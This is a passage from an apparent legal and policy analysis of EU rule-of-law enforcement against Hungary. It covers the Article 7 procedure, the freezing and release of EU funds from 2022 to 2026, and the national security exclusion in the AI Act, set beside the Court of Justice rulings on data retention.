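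A more favourable view is that the procedure built a record for others to use. One good example is from 2018, when an Irish judge had to decide whether to send a suspect to Poland under a European arrest warrant. The Court of Justice told her that the Commission's Article 7 proposal was particularly relevant to whether he could get a fair trial there. She still had to assess the risk to him personally, and the Irish courts eventually surrendered him.

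The evidence is weaker for Hungary. The Commission and the Council withheld EU money over many of the same problems, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee says those measures ran "in parallel" with Article 7, and the Commission could draw on its own annual reports. The record became more useful after the election. According to Wahl, the new government's June report addressed the concerns that the Parliament had set out in its proposal and later reports, and those that ministers had raised at the hearings.

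The Parliament blames the Council. In its November resolution, it says that ministers did not need unanimity to find a clear risk or to send recommendations, and that further delay would itself breach the rule of law. This is a fair criticism of the first stage, where the Council could have acted at any time in seven and a half years. But it does not explain the lack of sanctions, which Poland and later Slovakia would have vetoed even if the rest of the Council had been determined to impose them.

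Ministers also had reasons to avoid a vote. They needed Hungary's agreement on sanctions against Russia and aid to Ukraine, and the Parliament complained that Orbán's government used its veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. A failed vote would have let Orbán claim that the Council had cleared him. The Commission was also cautious and never proposed the second stage, although justice commissioner Michael McGrath said in November 2025 that it still shared many of the concerns of 2018 (bne IntelliNews, *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, 2025).

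Orbán's government objected that the procedure had become "political" and was being used to pressure Hungary into passing certain laws, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States highlight continuing concerns about rule of law in Hungary*. Article 7 is political by design, since governments judge one another and the Court of Justice can review only whether they followed the procedure. The bargaining over how to end the case partly supports Hungary's objection.

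### Proposals to revive it

In September 2025 the German Bar Association, the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law proposed a new Article 7 case against Hungary. According to Wahl's summary of their joint paper, the case would have accused Hungary of breaching solidarity in foreign and security policy, with the aim of removing Hungary's veto.

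An Article 7 case over Hungary's vetoes would have had some basis in the treaties. Article 2 mentions solidarity, and Article 24(3) obliges states to support the EU's foreign policy in a spirit of loyalty. Such a case would also have been easier to prove than one about judges or the media, because the other ministers were in the room when Hungary used its vetoes. The vetoes also directly affected governments that cared little about Hungary's internal affairs.

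However, the treaties give every state a veto in foreign policy, so it is hard to say when using it becomes disloyal. In January 2026 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had breached its duty of cooperation by voting against the EU's common position on cannabis at the United Nations, but the EU alone could decide that matter, unlike most foreign policy. A new case would also have needed the agreement of every other leader, including Fico, who shared some of Orbán's objections to EU policy on Ukraine. The change of government in Budapest removed the reason to bring one.

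The Parliament's proposals are more modest. It wants at least one hearing under each six-month Council presidency, published minutes, a deadline for deciding whether a risk exists, and a clear rule on when to move to the second stage. It also wants the Council to clarify which rights other than voting it could suspend, such as certain benefits of the internal market. Most of this would need only new Council guidelines. These changes would make it harder for ministers to leave a case unresolved, but a single veto could still block the second stage. Removing that veto would require a treaty change ratified by every state.

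### Whether a breach of one AI ban could be enough

The wording of Article 7 does not require more than one kind of breach. Unlike an infringement action, Article 7 also covers matters that EU law leaves to the member states. If a government invoked national security to exempt its cameras from the AI Act, the Council could still consider whether their use threatened the EU's values.

Article 7 requires a breach of the values in Article 2, so breaking a regulation is not enough by itself. In a 2003 communication on Article 7, the Commission wrote that the problem must go beyond individual situations and be systematic. The Court of Justice set a high threshold for Article 2 in the case on LGBT content, which suggests a similar approach. Scanning one march with live facial recognition would break Article 5 of the AI Act but fall far short of both standards. Using it for years to identify opponents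 at protests, in defiance of a judgment, could meet both, because it would damage freedom of assembly, privacy and the rule of law. A government able to do this for years would probably also have weakened the courts and regulators that should have stopped it, and the case against it would then include that damage too.

The November 2025 resolution suggests that the surveillance would carry little weight. The Parliament found a clear risk on the basis of twelve areas of concern "taken together". Facial recognition appears in two of the 81 recitals, once under privacy and once in passing in a complaint about the treatment of trade unions. The paragraphs that set out the Parliament's demands do not mention it, and they refer to the AI Act only once, over unlabelled deepfakes in the election campaign.

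## Withholding EU money: Hungary from 2022 to 2026

While ministers left the Article 7 case open, the EU withheld far more money from Hungary than any fine had cost it. In December 2022 the EU blocked most of the regional development funding that Hungary expected for 2021 to 2027, and nearly all of Hungary's share of the pandemic recovery fund. Hungary could still receive this money if it changed its laws in time, unlike money the EU deducts to collect unpaid fines.

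Three sets of rules allowed this. They overlapped, so one regulation could still block a payment after Hungary had satisfied another.

### Three ways to withhold money

| | Conditionality Regulation | Charter condition | Recovery fund milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Commission | Council approves the plan; Commission assesses each payment |
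| Majority in the Council | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | No vote | The same, for the plan |
| What counts as a failure | A breach of the rule of law that affects the EU budget directly enough | No effective means of respecting the Charter when spending the funds | A missed milestone |
| Blocked for Hungary | About €6.3 billion | Most of about €22 billion, including the €6.3 billion | About €10 billion |

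The Conditionality Regulation (2020/2092) has applied since January 2021. It covers breaches of the rule of law, such as threats to the independence of judges, that affect or seriously risk affecting the EU's budget or financial interests "in a sufficiently direct way". The Commission first writes to the government, which has between one and three months to answer. If the Commission is not satisfied, it proposes a measure such as suspending payments, and the Council normally decides within one to three months. The accused government keeps its vote, unlike under Article 7, but one friendly government cannot block the decision.

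The Charter condition is part of Regulation 2021/1060, the common rulebook for the cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions, and for several smaller funds. The Commission alone decides whether a state meets the condition. A state that fails can still start projects and submit its expenses, but the Commission does not reimburse them. States must keep meeting the condition until the programmes end, so the Commission can stop reimbursing a state it previously approved.

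The recovery fund pays for reforms and investments that a state has promised in a national plan. A missed promise is enough to hold up a payment, even if the state has broken no law. A committee of national experts reviews the Commission's payment decisions but can block one only by a qualified majority. Hungary's plan contained 27 "super milestones" on corruption, the courts and auditing, and Hungary had to meet all of them before the first regular payment.

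### The Court's approval of the Conditionality Regulation

Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's long-term budget in 2020 to stop the Conditionality Regulation. To get them to lift their veto, the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The two governments sued in March 2021, and the Full Court dismissed both actions on 16 February 2022 (Cases C-156/21 and C-157/21).

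Hungary and Poland mainly argued that only Article 7 allows the EU to act against breaches of the rule of law, and that the Regulation bypassed that article's voting requirements. The Court replied that the two serve different purposes. Article 7 lets the EU penalise any serious and persistent breach of its values, while the Regulation protects the budget, and the EU may attach conditions to its own money. Hungary and Poland also argued that the rule of law was too vague a standard. The Court answered that the principles of the rule of law were well established in its case law and in the states' own constitutional traditions.

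The Court upheld the Regulation because its scope is limited. The Court required a genuine link between the breach and the EU budget, so the EU cannot use the Regulation to punish a government simply for ignoring the law.

### The freeze of December 2022

The Commission opened the first case under the Regulation on 27 April 2022. It objected to the way Hungary awarded public contracts, conflicts of interest and the weak prosecution of corruption. Hungary offered 17 remedies, including a new Integrity Authority to monitor EU spending and a procedure that let people challenge a prosecutor's decision to drop a corruption case. The Commission concluded that Hungary had not carried out enough of them and proposed suspending 65% of the funding for three cohesion programmes, about €7.5 billion.

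On 15 December the Council reduced this to 55%, or €6.3 billion. The decision came 232 days after the Commission's first letter, much faster than any infringement action covered here. The Council also barred new EU contracts with Hungary's public interest trusts. Orbán's government had transferred most state universities to these foundations, many of which had politicians on their boards. Students and researchers at those universities lost access to the exchange programme Erasmus+ and the research programme Horizon Europe.

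The Commission applied the Charter condition in the same month. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes but suspended the payments because of four deficiencies, which concerned the independence of the courts, academic freedom, the right to asylum and the 2021 law on LGBT content. The deficiency concerning the courts applied to all the programmes, while the other three blocked only the parts of the spending they could affect.

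The Council also approved Hungary's recovery plan, shortly before a deadline after which the country would have lost most of the grants. The approval and the reduction to €6.3 billion were part of a bargain in which Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. Hungary was using its veto to press for money that the EU was withholding over the rule of law, which made the two negotiations hard to separate.

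### The €10.2 billion released in 2023

To unblock the cohesion funds, Hungary had to change its court system. Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026) lists several of the conditions. Hungary had to better protect the Kúria, its supreme court, from political influence, stop public authorities from challenging final judgments before the Constitutional Court, and remove the obstacles that kept judges from referring questions to the Court of Justice. After justice minister Judit Varga announced a technical agreement in April 2023, the Commission asked for two more rounds of changes.

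The reform also strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body mostly of judges chosen by other judges. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), the Council's opinions became binding on important questions about running the courts, and the government must now consult it on bills about the justice system.

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met the condition on judicial independence, which made the country eligible for about €10.2 billion. The EU's leaders met the next day to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to veto. He left the room, and the others agreed to open the talks.

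The European Parliament sued the Commission in March 2024 (Case C-225/24). *European Parliament will take the Eu Commission to court* (De La Feld, 2024) reports that MEPs suspected a deal. The Commission maintained that it had fully complied with EU law. In *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (2025), Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP who helped to start the lawsuit, asks whether the Commission had used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval.

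The timing supports the suspicion, and so does a remark by Orbán. Telex reported that when someone asked him about the blocked funds at a party event in the summer of 2023, he pointed out that an increase in the EU budget needed unanimity. But the Commission could not have waited indefinitely, because the rules give it three months to assess a state's claim that it has met a condition. And if there was a deal, the EU got only part of what it wanted, because Orbán blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine at the same summit and held out until February.

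Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion of 12 February 2026 advised the Court of Justice to annul the decision. In her view, once the Commission has set detailed requirements, it may not enable payment until the state has met all of them, and the reforms must be in force and applied. The Commission had accepted some reforms that did not meet this standard, without explaining why. It had also failed to examine properly the changes at the Kúria, appointments to the Constitutional Court and judges' freedom to refer questions to the Court of Justice, or to deal adequately with later laws that could cancel out the reforms. However, she found too little evidence that the Commission had misused its powers by making a deal.

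The Commission never published its decision, as eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes. Ćapeta argued that the Commission owed an explanation to the EU's citizens as well as to Hungary, because it was releasing public money it had withheld over the rule of law.

Liboreiro writes that the Court typically follows such opinions. In August 2026 eucrim's *Case C-225/24* still listed the opinion as the latest stage, and no judgment seems to have followed since. An annulment would require the Commission to decide again, but Hungary would not necessarily have to repay anything, because the Court can preserve the effects of a decision it annuls and the Commission could take account of the reforms of 2026. The judgment would matter more for later cases, because it would settle how much freedom the Commission has to accept half-finished reforms.

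### Money lost for good

The EU budgets its spending by year. A state permanently loses a yearly amount suspended under the Conditionality Regulation if the Council has not lifted the suspension by the end of the second year after that budget year. Hungary lost the amount for 2022 at the end of 2024, and the amount for 2023 at the end of 2025. Each was a little over €1 billion, so only €4.2 billion of the €6.3 billion frozen in 2022 was left to release in 2026.

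Despite these losses, Orbán's government did not meet the remaining conditions. In late 2024 it offered new conflict-of-interest rules for the university trusts, but the Commission found them inadequate. A year later, Hungarian civil society groups found no progress in many areas. Wahl reports that they thought the government treated the conditions as a "ticking-the-box" exercise at best.

The government also looked for ways to get the money without meeting the conditions. In September 2025, according to Wahl, the Commission let it reassign €545 million of frozen cohesion money to other purposes. Hungary still could not draw on the money because it had not met the condition on academic freedom, but MEPs worried that the conditions for the new purposes would be easier to meet. In December the Parliament called for the EU to suspend a much larger share of Hungary's funds.

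### The agreements of 2026

WHTC reported that Péter Magyar had made unblocking the money a central promise of his campaign, after three years of economic stagnation in Hungary. On 29 May 2026, less than three weeks after he took office, he and Ursula von der Leyen agreed on terms. According to Wahl, Hungary would receive €10 billion from the recovery fund and €6.4 billion in cohesion money if it carried out the necessary reforms. The terms focused on corruption, a revised investment plan, the super milestones and fundamental rights, "notably academic freedom".

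The recovery fund was urgent because states had to meet their milestones by 31 August 2026 and the Commission can make no payments after 31 December. Hungary submitted a revised plan in June, when MEPs were asking for more openness about the €16.4 billion (Euronews, *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency*, 2026).

Parliament adopted most of the anti-corruption laws that month. The laws gave the Integrity Authority more effective powers, tightened the rules on officials' asset declarations and made private equity funds more transparent. Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. The government abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, an agency set up in 2023 to investigate people and groups suspected of serving foreign interests, and began to phase out the public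 interest trusts. By October it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026).

The Commission proposed ending the suspension on 23 September, and the Council agreed on 13 October. This released the remaining €4.2 billion, 79 days before Hungary would have lost another yearly amount. The universities also regained access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, though the programmes may not resume until spring 2027. The dispute over who sat on the universities' boards will therefore have left some students without the usual access to Erasmus+ for their whole degree.

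On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the recovery money. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that officials expected only a "minimal" deduction. The unmet condition was presumably not a super milestone, because failing to meet any of those would have held up the whole sum.

The May terms included about €2.2 billion of cohesion money beyond the €4.2 billion. Most of it was probably blocked under the Charter condition, and it is unclear whether the Commission has released the money.

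### Did the money change anything?

The judicial reform of 2023 is the best evidence that withholding money changed Hungary's conduct before the election. Orbán's government had spent a decade bringing the courts under closer political influence, and it probably would not have strengthened the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, if billions of euros had not depended on doing so. The reform also had practical effects. The European Commission records that the council rejected two decisions to cancel competitions for judges' posts and blocked several transfers of judges. In February 2026 the council challenged an emergency decree that ordered courts to drop pending cases about a levy on local governments. The Constitutional Court annulled those provisions on 6 May, three days before Magyar took office.

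But a government can concede a reform and still put pressure on judges by other means. In late 2025, smear campaigns used leaked personal data to target judges. The presidents of their courts opened internal investigations into the judges instead of condemning the attacks. The share of Hungarians who rated the independence of their courts as good fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2026. Public opinion is an imperfect measure of what happens in courtrooms, but it gives no sign that the reform restored confidence.

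Orbán gave way on the courts, where €10.2 billion was at stake, and created an Integrity Authority that still lacked effective powers when he left office. He kept the rules on asylum and LGBT content and his allies' hold on the universities, although the EU withheld money over all three. Those sums were smaller, and the asylum and LGBT rules were popular with his voters. Withholding money seems to have worked where the sum was large and the concession did him little political harm, or where the government could weaken the concession later.

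Critics such as the Parliament's majority conclude that the EU should have withheld more and released nothing early. Events in 2023 partly support them. Once the €10.2 billion was available, Hungary had less reason to complete the other reforms, and it met none of the remaining Charter conditions before the election. However, a government that gets nothing until it has done everything may decide not to start. Ćapeta's rule would make the Commission's demands more credible, but the Commission could reward partial progress only if it had divided up its demands with that in mind from the outset.

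The rapid reforms of 2026 are harder to credit to the money. When von der Leyen addressed Hungary's parliament in October, she presented the restored funding as a result of the country's steps on corruption and the rule of law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU restores funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (2026). But Magyar's party had campaigned against corruption and would probably have passed many of these laws anyway. The conditions gave the new government a list and a deadline, which explains the speed of the reforms better than the change of course, which came with the election.

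### How quickly to pay a new government

When a government that wants to comply replaces one that did not, the EU has to decide how much proof to demand. Two contributions from spring 2026, both summarised by Wahl, argued for caution. On 25 May the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele wrote on Verfassungsblog that the EU should pay only when the required laws have been passed and are "actually being applied". They pointed to Poland, where they thought the Commission had acted too fast after the 2023 election. In February 2024 it had cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, based on Donald Tusk's plan for the courts.

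A week later, Gábor Spuller, a legal adviser, called for more in a post on European Law Blog. He thought it would be a mistake for the Commission to check only whether the old violations had stopped, and that it should also ask whether Hungary was rebuilding independent institutions in a transparent and accountable way.

His concern applies to some of what the new government did next. The constitutional amendment of July 2026 immediately ended President Tamás Sulyok's term and reintroduced an age limit that removed four Constitutional Court judges in September. It also restored the court's full jurisdiction and its right to choose its own president. Removing officials loyal to Orbán may have been necessary for reform, but the EU had condemned Orbán's government for forcing judges out by lowering their retirement age. Whether the institutions are independent will become clear only when they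 rule against Magyar.

That could take years, and the recovery money had to be paid by the end of 2026. Under Spuller's test, Hungary would probably have lost all of it, and the government carrying out the reforms would have borne the loss. Morijn and Scheppele's test was more practical but still hard to meet in full. In July the European Commission found no progress towards a convincing record of prosecutions for high-level corruption, because the new measures had not yet taken effect. Ten weeks later, it proposed releasing the €4.2 billion.

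Three MEPs, including Freund, who had fought the release of funds in 2023, visited Budapest around the end of September to check the reforms. In *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*, Freund (2026) reports that the delegation agreed with the Commission that the reforms largely met the conditions, though it remained to be seen whether they would work in practice. The Commission was probably right to pay, because Hungary had adopted the laws, which put it well ahead of where Poland was in early 2024. But the EU has now given up much of its leverage over how Hungary applies them.

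### Could the EU withhold money over facial recognition?

Article 3 of the Conditionality Regulation lists, as an example of a breach of the rule of law, a failure to prevent or correct unlawful decisions by public authorities, "including by law-enforcement authorities". A government that let police scan demonstrators in defiance of a judgment would fit that description.

A breach of the AI prohibitions is hard to link to the EU budget, and the Court requires a genuine link. Article 4 concentrates on the bodies that spend, audit and protect EU money, and on the courts that review them. Police use of facial recognition at a march does not normally affect how a ministry awards a motorway contract. One could argue that a state that ignores judgments about surveillance will also ignore judgments about fraud, but this is a prediction about the government's character.

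Such a link would exist if EU money had paid for the system. Suppose a city bought cameras with €5 million from a cohesion programme and police used them for live recognition in breach of Article 5 of the AI Act. Any measure must be proportionate to the effect on the budget, so the Council could justify suspending about €5 million but not billions. The Council would hardly need the Regulation for this, because the funds' ordinary rules already allow the Commission to refuse to pay for unlawful spending.

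The Regulation would be more useful against a government that had also weakened the courts. The Commission could then base its case on the harm to judicial review of EU spending and use the unlawful facial recognition as further evidence. That evidence would add little to the legal argument, but restoring independent courts would help the people police had scanned.

The Charter condition looks more promising. It does not require damage to the budget, and the Commission needs no votes in the Council. Live facial recognition at a protest would interfere with several Charter rights. The procedure is also quick in principle. The Commission tells the state that it no longer meets the condition, and the state has a month to object.

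The condition still has a limit, because Article 9(1) of Regulation 2021/1060 requires respect for the Charter only "in the implementation of the Funds". The Commission read this broadly in 2022 when it held back money over the content law and asylum. It could do the same over police technology, most easily for programmes that pay for policing. The regulation also governs the Internal Security Fund, which supports police forces and their equipment, but that fund has less than €2 billion for the whole EU over seven years, so Hungary's share is far too small to worry a determined government. To block larger sums, the Commission would have to show that illegal face matching affected other programmes, such as one for city centres or digital services. A court might accept that for a programme that paid for cameras or databases, but probably not for one that paid for sewers.

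Hungary offers a partial test of withholding money. The Charter condition did not deter the Pride ban of March 2025, although the EU had been withholding money for more than two years over the 2021 content law behind the ban. The Commission could have announced that it would not release that money while the assembly ban and the new matching rule remained. There is no sign that it did. The demand might have failed, but the Commission could have made it without proving that any match was "real-time".

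The EU missed a better opportunity in 2026, when it was negotiating with a government that wanted an agreement. The priorities announced in May did not include facial recognition. In July the European Commission still described the lack of safeguards and effective oversight for secret surveillance as a concern, but this concern did not delay the October release. Repealing a rule that lets police match faces over any petty offence would have been a very small concession for Magyar compared with the €16.4 billion on offer.

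### The next long-term budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Each state would have a single national plan in place of separate programmes for regions, farming, fisheries, migration and internal security. These plans would make up more than two fifths of the budget, and the EU would pay states as they met agreed milestones, much as it does now under the recovery fund.

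The Conditionality Regulation would continue to apply to the whole budget. Respect for the Charter and the rule of law would also become a condition for the national plans, including farm payments, which the present Charter condition does not cover. If a state lost money because of breaches, the EU could spend that money through programmes the Commission manages itself, such as those that support civil society. This might worry a government more than letting the funds expire, because they would go to groups it dislikes.

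The milestones could be the most useful part for enforcing the AI Act. They do not depend on damage to the budget, so a plan could require a state to repeal a law on facial recognition or give its regulator access to police records. The Council would approve each plan by qualified majority, so one friendly government could not block it. But the state drafts its own plan and negotiates it with the Commission, and they would have to weigh surveillance against pensions, railways and corruption when deciding what to include.

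The proposal may also change before it becomes law. The long-term budget needs the agreement of every government and the Parliament's consent, so a government that expects to break the conditions can demand weaker ones in return for its vote, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020. Wahl reports that Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia agreed in June 2026 to work together to protect cohesion and farm funding.

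## National security as a defence: phone data, spyware and the AI Act's exclusion

Court orders, fines and most funding conditions depend on a breach of EU law. A government that scanned a crowd with live facial recognition could deny a breach by claiming it was protecting national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each state, and the AI Act excludes it from its scope. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) noted in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that Hungary had not used this defence for its Pride law by February 2026. But governments have made the same claim about phone records for years, and Hungary has made it about spyware.

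### The wording of Article 2(3)

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints the exclusion in full. Its first sentence exempts areas outside EU law and member states' powers over national security, whichever body a state entrusts with those powers. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" their sale or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

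The words "in so far" tie the exclusion to a particular use, so the same software can move in and out of the Act's scope as its use changes. "Exclusively" means that a second purpose brings the use back under the Act. If an intelligence service scans a railway station for a foreign agent and also looks for people with unpaid fines, the Act applies.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private firm that runs a scan for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself. But a government cannot avoid the Act by giving a police task to its intelligence service, because whether the Act applies depends on the scan's purpose.

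Recital 24 deals with systems that serve more than one purpose. The answers below follow from the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A system built for national security serves only that purpose | No |
| Police use a system built for national security, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
| A company sells a system for both national security and policing | Yes, to the company; an intelligence service can still use the system outside the Act |
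| An intelligence service uses a system sold for policing | Not to that use |

The ban on live facial recognition covers only use, so it matters why someone ran a particular scan, not where the software came from. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that police work includes preventing threats to public security, and that AI used for such work always falls under the Act. A government seeking to escape the ban would therefore have to show that it faced a threat to national security, not merely to public security.

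### How the exclusion got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI for military purposes. In the Council, governments added national security to the exclusion. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of ambassadors' meetings, which they report in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. The minutes show that France insisted on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to stay "at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

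France was defending wording that other governments had already largely accepted. A month earlier, a document from the Czech presidency of the Council treated national security as outside the Act, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*. The European Parliament resisted, but a participant on its side of the talks told Maggiore and colleagues that this was one of the toughest battles and that Parliament lost it.

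Some of the same governments had sought such an exclusion before. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), University of Amsterdam researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that the Council proposed almost identical wording in 2021 for an electronic privacy regulation that the EU never adopted. She reads the proposal as a response to a defeat in the Court of Justice in 2020. Disclose's *France and six European states unite to authorise the spying on journalists* (2023) reported that seven states, including France, Italy and Sweden, sought a similar exemption in the EU's media freedom law in 2023 so that they could put journalists under surveillance on national security grounds.

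The AI Act excludes uses for national security purposes, but police do not have such a purpose merely because they have national security concerns. Maggiore and colleagues therefore overstate what the governments won when they conclude that police with such concerns could now freely scan climate or political protests. The Court of Justice ultimately decides what counts as a national security purpose, and it has already set limits in a series of cases about phone records.

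### The rulings on phone and internet records

Phone and internet companies record who contacted whom, when and from where. A 2006 EU directive made them keep these records on all their customers for six months to two years, so that police could consult them. The records can reveal a person's friends, illnesses, political activity and daily movements, even though they do not contain what people said.

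| Year | Case | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Digital Rights Ireland* | The directive is invalid because it interferes with privacy more than is strictly necessary |
| 2016 | *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* | States may not impose blanket retention through their own laws to fight crime |
| 2020 | *Privacy International* | States may not make companies pass everyone's records to the intelligence services, even for national security |
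| 2020 | *La Quadrature du Net* | States may order blanket retention for a limited time while they face a serious threat to national security |
| 2022 | *Garda Síochána* and *SpaceNet* | Serious crime does not justify blanket retention |
| 2024 | *La Quadrature du Net II* | States may require blanket retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data |

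In the 2020 cases, several governments argued that the Court could not examine their laws, because the laws protected national security, which Article 4(2) reserved to them. The Court disagreed, according to its press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020). EU privacy law covers how a company handles customer data, so it covers a national law that makes the company store that data or hand it over. The Court held in *Privacy International* that the aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable".

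European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) expected this to help close a long debate about the limits of EU law. But if an intelligence service collects the data itself, without requiring a company to do anything, the 2020 judgments leave the matter to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The 2016 directive on police data applies only if the data is collected for law enforcement.

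### The Court's test for a national security claim

The Court defines national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country's basic structures. The Commission's guidelines note that it does not include road safety or the organisation of the courts. In the case about disciplining judges, Poland had tried to argue that the organisation of its courts was a matter of national security.

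A threat to national security must also differ in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of disturbances or serious crimes, which is a matter of public security. To justify blanket retention, the threat must be "genuine and present or foreseeable", and in *SpaceNet* the Court required sufficiently concrete circumstances. A court or an independent body must be able to check that the threat exists, and its decision must bind the government.

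A state that invokes national security has to support its claim. In *Commission v Poland* (2020), a case about the relocation of asylum seekers, the Court interpreted member states' powers over internal security strictly and required a government that relies on them to prove that it needs to depart from EU law.

Vogiatzoglou objects that the line between the two kinds of security is hard to draw. EU law defines both by reference to the same fundamental interests, and it is unclear when a foreseeable threat becomes a permanent one. The objection is strong for a software company that must know in advance which rules its product has to meet. It is weaker for a single police operation, because a judge can ask what threat the police had identified that day and what evidence they had.

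The conditions for blanket retention come from laws on electronic communications, and Prabu and Wisniak treat their extension to AI as an open question. The definition of national security should apply to AI more easily, since Article 2(3) uses the same term and Recital 24 refers to the same treaty article. The conditions on time limits and independent review may not apply, because they come from privacy rules that applied to the phone companies, whereas a scan that is really for national security is outside the AI Act.

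### How states kept their retention laws

France had one of the broadest data retention laws and went furthest to save it. Its government asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to rule that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. The French judges declined on 21 April 2021. The Conseil d'État's *Connection data* explains that they instead examined whether EU law would endanger French constitutional requirements, such as fighting terrorism and finding criminals, that EU law did not protect equally well.

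The Conseil d'État then kept most of the system. It declared blanket retention for ordinary policing unlawful, except for less sensitive data such as names and IP addresses. But it accepted that France faced a serious threat to national security, so companies still had to keep everyone's records. Police investigating a serious crime could have companies "freeze" relevant records from those kept for national security. The court required the government to reassess the threat regularly and to make an independent authority's decisions on intelligence requests binding.

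The judges had a practical objection to the Court of Justice's suggestion of limiting retention to particular people or areas, because nobody can name in advance who will commit a crime or where. Their account of the threat is harder to defend. According to a critical analysis on about:intel, written by participants in the case, they included industrial espionage and the rise of radical political groups in the threat and dated it back to 2015. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that police investigating serious crime may not use records kept for national security, which leaves the French solution with little support in EU law.

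In October 2021 the French prime minister cited a "grave and current" threat and ordered companies to keep the records for a year (Journal officiel, *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021*, 2021). The next order followed almost exactly a year later. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, describe retention for national security as permanent in practice in both France and Denmark. The Court had allowed states to extend an order if the threat persists and set no maximum, so a government can formally comply with the ruling by renewing the order every year.

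Belgium's Constitutional Court did the opposite and annulled the national law on 22 April 2021, a day after the French decision. BRIDGE Network says the court followed the Court of Justice's ruling exactly. Parliament then adopted a new law in 2022, Belgium's third. It limits retention to particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign against mass surveillance, say the criteria cover nearly the whole country.

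Other states left their laws in place. The *STOPdataRetention Open Letter* (2018) counted at least 17 member states that still applied such laws four years after the first judgment. Czech law made companies store everyone's records for six months, and the journalist Jan Cibulka sued the state over it. On 8 January 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that this breached EU law. The government had cited the war in Ukraine and the general security situation. According to heise online's *Czech Republic*, the judges replied that the law required retention regardless of the security situation, and ordered the ministry to apologise to Cibulka. Šedová (2026) reports in *Supreme Court* that they called the breach long-standing and particularly serious. But the ruling did not repeal the storage duty, and campaigners were still pressing for a new law to end it.

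### Why the Commission did not sue

Before 2014 the Commission was quick to enforce the retention directive. It took states to court for failing to introduce retention, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ordered Sweden to pay €3 million for its delay. After the Court declared the directive invalid, the Commission acted less vigorously against states that still required retention.

In 2015 EDRi sent the Commission an analysis of data retention laws in at least six countries that appeared to violate the Charter, and the Commission chose to monitor them (EDRi's *European Commission will monitor existing EU data retention laws*). That September the Commission denied press reports that it was threatening to sue Germany, and said that whether to have a retention law was "a national decision" (Statewatch's *European Commission statement on national data retention laws*). This was technically true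 because no EU law required retention any longer, but the electronic privacy directive and the Charter still limited what a state could choose. Digital Freedom Fund's *Europe’s Data Retention Saga and its Risks for Digital Rights* records that the Commission refused to open any infringement procedures, which left enforcement to campaigners and national courts.

The Commission had reasons not to sue. It would have had to act against most member states over a power their police valued, and it agreed with them on the substance. It had defended blanket retention in court since 2014, and by July 2026 it was considering a new EU framework, according to Vidal (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. A group of large states that together defied the ban on live facial recognition might receive the same tolerance, but a government that defied it alone could not count on it.

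Resistance by states also seems to have changed the law. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed letting states require blanket retention of all traffic and location data, under strict conditions, for purposes including fighting crime. According to the press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), companies would have to keep the categories of data separate so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. He still found that the Belgian rules before the Court broke EU law. Berthélémy and Lund note that in an earlier case he had asked for a more "pragmatic" approach because states refused to apply the existing one, and the Court had followed him. The Court was due to rule on the new proposal later.

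The Court of Justice could soften the rules on phone records because it had largely made them. It has less freedom with Article 5 of the AI Act, because legislators wrote the ban and its exceptions into the text. Governments that wanted a weaker ban would have to persuade the Council and Parliament to amend it.

### Pegasus in Hungary

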